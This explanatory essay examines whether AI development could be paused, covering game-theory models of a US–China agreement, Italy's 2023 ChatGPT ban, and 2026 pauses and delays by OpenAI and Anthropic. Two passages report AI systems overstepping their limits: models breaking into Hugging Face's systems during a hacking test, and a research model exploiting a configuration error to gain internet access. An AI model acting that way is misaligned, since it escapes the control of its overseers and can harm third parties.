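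*AI 2040*, a critical essay, points out another gap in Plan A. The plan explains how each country could watch and punish the other but says almost nothing about how the two would make decisions together. They might both keep the agreement for years and then disagree about whether AI was safe enough to restart.

*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* predicts that a complete and permanent pause would almost certainly fall apart within years or decades, and that the risk from secret projects would grow the longer it lasted. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a stricter agreement than Plan A, with limits on the scale of AI training until developers can build superintelligence safely. It concedes that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections could expose sensitive information and that industry and financial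 markets would suffer, but it judges a race to be more dangerous.

### How far to trust the dates

Gan describes the dates as limits for one set of inputs, not as forecasts of how long a treaty would last. Some inputs have little effect on the dates. For example, if AI took 36 months instead of 18 to get from the first milestone to the second, the agreement would hold until month 19.1.

The level of danger matters much more. In the game, the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both countries comply and 40 percent if both race, while the simulations give 2.3 and 80 percent. With the simulations' numbers, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than race, so its threat to restart would not be believable. After about six months of safety research, the race would be less deadly and the threat believable, and the agreement would hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder scenario,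 where full-speed development carries a 25 percent risk, the agreement is worth so little that it holds only until month 0.1 at the same monitoring cost.

The benefit of cheating is also uncertain. Gan treats the leader as having lost its position once the follower overtakes it. But if the follower cheated from the first day and the leader did nothing for the full 36 months, the leader would still reach the final milestone first, because it does research much faster once it restarts. Cheating would therefore benefit a country only if it could use a temporary lead decisively, such as by disabling its rival's weapons or sabotaging its data centres. Otherwise, a secret advance by the follower would threaten the agreement much less.

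All of these models have two players, a reasonable simplification while the United States and China lead in AI. But Roussel and colleagues expect that more competitors would leave less room for a pause. In Forethought's example, if Europe caught up, some of its data centres would be within reach of China but not of the United States, so the United States would have to trust China to destroy them. On the other hand, Gan's game covers only one round of decisions at a time, and countries that expected to renew an agreement repeatedly would have more to lose by breaking it.

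The model's least certain inputs are the values it assigns to what governments want. Gan gives survival by itself a value of 1 and control over the world after AI a value of 4, and notes that no evidence supports either number. If survival were worth somewhat more, the agreement would last longer, because both countries would have more to gain from it. But if survival were worth more than 3, with everything else unchanged, a country that caught its rival cheating would rather wait than race. The rival would know this and cheat, however good the inspections were. Both countries would stop wanting to cheat only if survival were worth more than 8, twice the value of control. A government that cares a good deal about catastrophe, but not enough to give up the chance of winning, could therefore be a worse partner than one that cares less.

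## What happened when AI was held back

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority found that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, broke privacy law, and Italians lost access to it. The service came back four weeks later, after OpenAI told people more about how it used their data and gave them more ways to object. The block came without warning and covered only one country, so economists could compare Italians with other Europeans who still had access.

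### Four weeks without ChatGPT

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied how Italy's block on ChatGPT affected programmers. They tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They then compared the change in Italy with the change elsewhere, a method called difference-in-differences. If output fell by 30 percent in Italy and 10 percent elsewhere, for example, they would attribute 20 percentage points to the block. Italian output dropped by around 50 percent in the first two business days after the block and then recovered. Even if the programmers never made up the lost work, the loss would equal one working day, or about 5 percent of a month's output.

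Many people found ways around the block, so the recovery does not show that programmers had learned to do without ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italy with a weighted mix of other countries whose internet habits had matched Italy's before the block. They found that Italians made significantly more use of tools for bypassing censorship, such as Tor, a network that hides a user's location.

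A later version of the paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), replaces the first, and its findings are much less dramatic. It covers more than 36,000 GitHub users and finds that the least experienced Italians briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks. *Beyond Code* (2025), a separate study, estimates the loss at 8.7 percent in the first week. It measures only that week because searches for "VPN", software that makes a user appear to be in another country, rose during the ban. If a third of programmers had kept their access that way, a true loss of 12 percent would have been measured as 8 percent.

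These results differ too much to support a single figure. The first week of the block was also the week before Easter, when small differences in holidays could affect the comparison. The effect on programmers was probably modest, and it may not have been a loss for all of them.

Investors seem to have taken the ban more seriously. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) found in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* that Italian firms more exposed to generative AI lost about 9 percent of their market value during the ban relative to less exposed firms. Smaller firms suffered more. The study matched Italian firms with similar ones elsewhere in Europe, according to a summary of the paper by the asset manager Mirova.

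Four weeks of lost work cannot explain a 9 percent fall in share prices. A firm worth 15 times its annual profit would lose only about half a percent of its value if it earned nothing for four weeks. Either investors feared a block lasting years or stricter rules to follow, or something else depressed these shares. The fall is therefore better evidence of what investors expected a long ban to cost than of what a short one did cost.

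In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues also studied financial analysts, whose work is easier to observe. Using software that detects AI-written text, they found that analysts in Italy used less AI during the ban. These analysts also issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies.

Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT is weak evidence of what would happen if a country refused AI for years. ChatGPT was four months old, and hardly any firm had reorganised its work around it. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology, stayed available. A sudden block also causes temporary disruption, whereas the harm from falling behind would take longer than four weeks to appear. The ban also left people free to develop AI. China, which had already blocked ChatGPT, built its own chatbots, so even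 a long ban on a foreign product need not mean refusing the technology.

### Nineteen days in June, and OpenAI's pauses

The 2026 episodes are closer to what a pause would involve, because they held back leading AI companies. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An executive order in June had called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government early access to new models, and had stated that it created no licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result was a licensing system in practice.

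Anthropic lost 19 days of business from its best products but kept the models and what its engineers had learned by building them. OpenAI, its closest rival, could not take full advantage because it limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A government can restrain all its companies at once, so that none of them loses much ground to the others, but it has no such power over companies abroad.

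OpenAI then chose to slow down. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, a statement of 18 August, it said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for doing well. OpenAI gave two reasons for the pause. In July, its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test of their hacking ability. Early tests also suggested that the hacking abilities of a forthcoming model, Astra, might be dangerous enough to reach the "Critical" level in OpenAI's safety rules. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* adds that the largest planned run stayed on hold while smaller runs and evaluations continued.

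In September one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The company had resumed training by 24 October, after a security overhaul, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report in The Jakarta Post.

The losses from this are hard to estimate. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted that putting more emphasis on safety would have drawbacks but thought it worthwhile to maintain confidence in American AI companies. OpenAI also ruled out listing its shares in 2026 because of safety concerns. Curry (2026), in *OpenAI’s 2026 IPO Delay*, notes that this could leave more room for Anthropic's own listing. A company considering holding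 back has to worry about giving a rival this kind of advantage.

Anthropic did not publicly treat the pause as a chance to pull ahead. In September Amodei called on all the leading companies to slow down. Altman and Elon Musk, whose company also builds frontier models, quickly supported the call, according to Goertzel's *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious, and the White House objected.

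### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first big stage of building a model, when it learns from a huge amount of text and other data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights from theft. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

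Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Customers kept access to all of Anthropic's existing models. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

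How much a six-week delay matters depends on the rival. Amodei calls it "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a company three months ahead of its nearest competitor really lost six weeks, it would lose almost half of that lead, but only between an eighth and a quarter of its lead over a Chinese company 6 to 12 months behind. Even if the delay ruined the company, the United States might lose nothing, since another American company could take over the lead.

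Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the AI Futures Project's model. The model simulates how AI speeds up AI research under many different assumptions. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. Engineers can spend the six weeks testing better methods on a smaller scale, then use them in the big run when it starts in January. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the effect of the delay.

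In the same model, the 14-day wait would have a larger effect than the six-week delay if Anthropic kept to it the whole time AI was rapidly improving itself. It would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei suggests a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which would postpone the automation of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland assumes, generously, that such a rule would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model.

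A waiting period has more effect than the one-time pretraining delay because it interrupts the loop in which each model helps build the next, and it does so for every model. Researchers can still use the previous model while they wait, so the total postponement is much shorter than the sum of the waits.

These are model outputs with wide ranges of uncertainty, and nobody can check them against what would have happened if Anthropic had started on time. The delay may not even have been a sacrifice. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another reader replied that if such a public statement were a cover for racing ahead, somebody inside the company would probably expose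 it.

OpenAI responded within hours but did not promise a matching delay. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that both companies have acknowledged the competitive disadvantages of slowing down.

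### How much room a leader has

One of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest. Epoch AI, a research group, made this estimate in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), which compares a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips do less computing for the same power.

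Amodei estimates that Chinese models are only 6 to 12 months behind, despite the fourteen-to-one ratio in America's favor. The AI Futures Project assumes a shorter lag of four to eight months for a follower. Amodei campaigns for export controls on chips, so his estimate isn't neutral, but overstating the American lead would hardly help that campaign.

Part of the difference arises because Epoch AI compared two buildings rather than two countries, and a company can spread its work over several sites or rent computers abroad. But even with a complete count, a lead in computing power would differ from a lead in capability.

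A follower needs fewer chips than the leader to build one good model. AI companies use much of their computing power to serve customers and to run experiments, many of which fail. A follower with fewer customers can put a larger share into a single training run, and it can skip experiments whose results it already knows.

More computing power also brings diminishing returns. In Gan's model, a fourteenfold advantage would make research less than four times as fast.

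Methods also improve, so the same result needs less computing every year. Suppose, for illustration, that the computing needed falls by two thirds a year. A developer with a fourteenth of the leader's computing power could match the leader's current model in about two and a half years without copying anything.

Followers copy the leader by reading published research, hiring people who know how the leader works, and training their own models on the answers of the leader's models, a practice called distillation. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI have recently made distillation much harder for Chinese companies, and that those companies have begun to fall behind as a result. If so, the leader's room to delay comes partly from secrecy and security, and a company that spends a six-week delay protecting its weights might end it with a longer lead.

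Many of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, which means anyone can download them. A country that stopped building AI could keep using these models, just as Europe's livestock farmers keep importing genetically modified soy. But it could count on this only while Chinese companies kept publishing their best work, and those companies would have a good reason to stop once they were ahead.

The gap in chips could matter more when AI does the research. A country with fourteen times as many chips can then run fourteen times as many artificial researchers, though they won't make fourteen times as much progress. That country could also restart faster after a pause. If followers slow down as they catch up, as in Gan's model, a leader that is 6 to 12 months ahead could perhaps pause for slightly longer than that before losing its lead, but nobody has tried this.

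### Affordable, and not very effective

Short delays have been manageable so far. Anthropic was still at the forefront of AI development five months after the government made it withdraw its best models, and OpenAI resumed training its largest models. Amodei argues that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to slow China down. Mowshowitz agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), though he considers Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate.

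They also did little harm because they stopped so little. The June order withdrew finished models, OpenAI's August pause left smaller training runs going, and Anthropic is continuing its research while it delays its large training run. The companies that delayed voluntarily had presumably worked out first that they could survive it. Even the longest delay was a small fraction of the six months proposed in the 2023 open letter.

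These cases also don't isolate the effect of holding back, because the two leading American companies both faced restrictions in June and both slowed parts of their work between August and December. A company that paused while its nearest rival went at full speed might have lost much more. Anthropic has doubted the value of such a pause. In a comment on Amodei's September essay, the blogger Stephen Downes quotes the company as saying that a halt by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that is missing.

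The best argument for small unilateral steps is that others may copy them. Amodei describes a "race to the top" in which a responsible practice attracts talented staff, and competitors adopt it to keep up. Outside evaluation shows some sign of this. In September, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee, and it has begun to do so. According to the November essay, a White House accord on superintelligence has since advocated similar steps for the whole industry. However, letting in an evaluator is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than giving up months of progress, so it is weak evidence that rivals would copy a long delay.

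Lifland doubts that the United States could delay AI development long enough on its own without falling behind China. The AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead over China is "nowhere near that long". It proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume research and go as slowly as it could without losing.

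Amodei and Lifland disagree more about how much extra time the United States needs to make advanced AI safe than about how much it has. If a few months are enough, the leading country can probably take them on its own. If it takes five years, a lead of 6 to 12 months covers at most a fifth of that time, and getting the rest depends on China.
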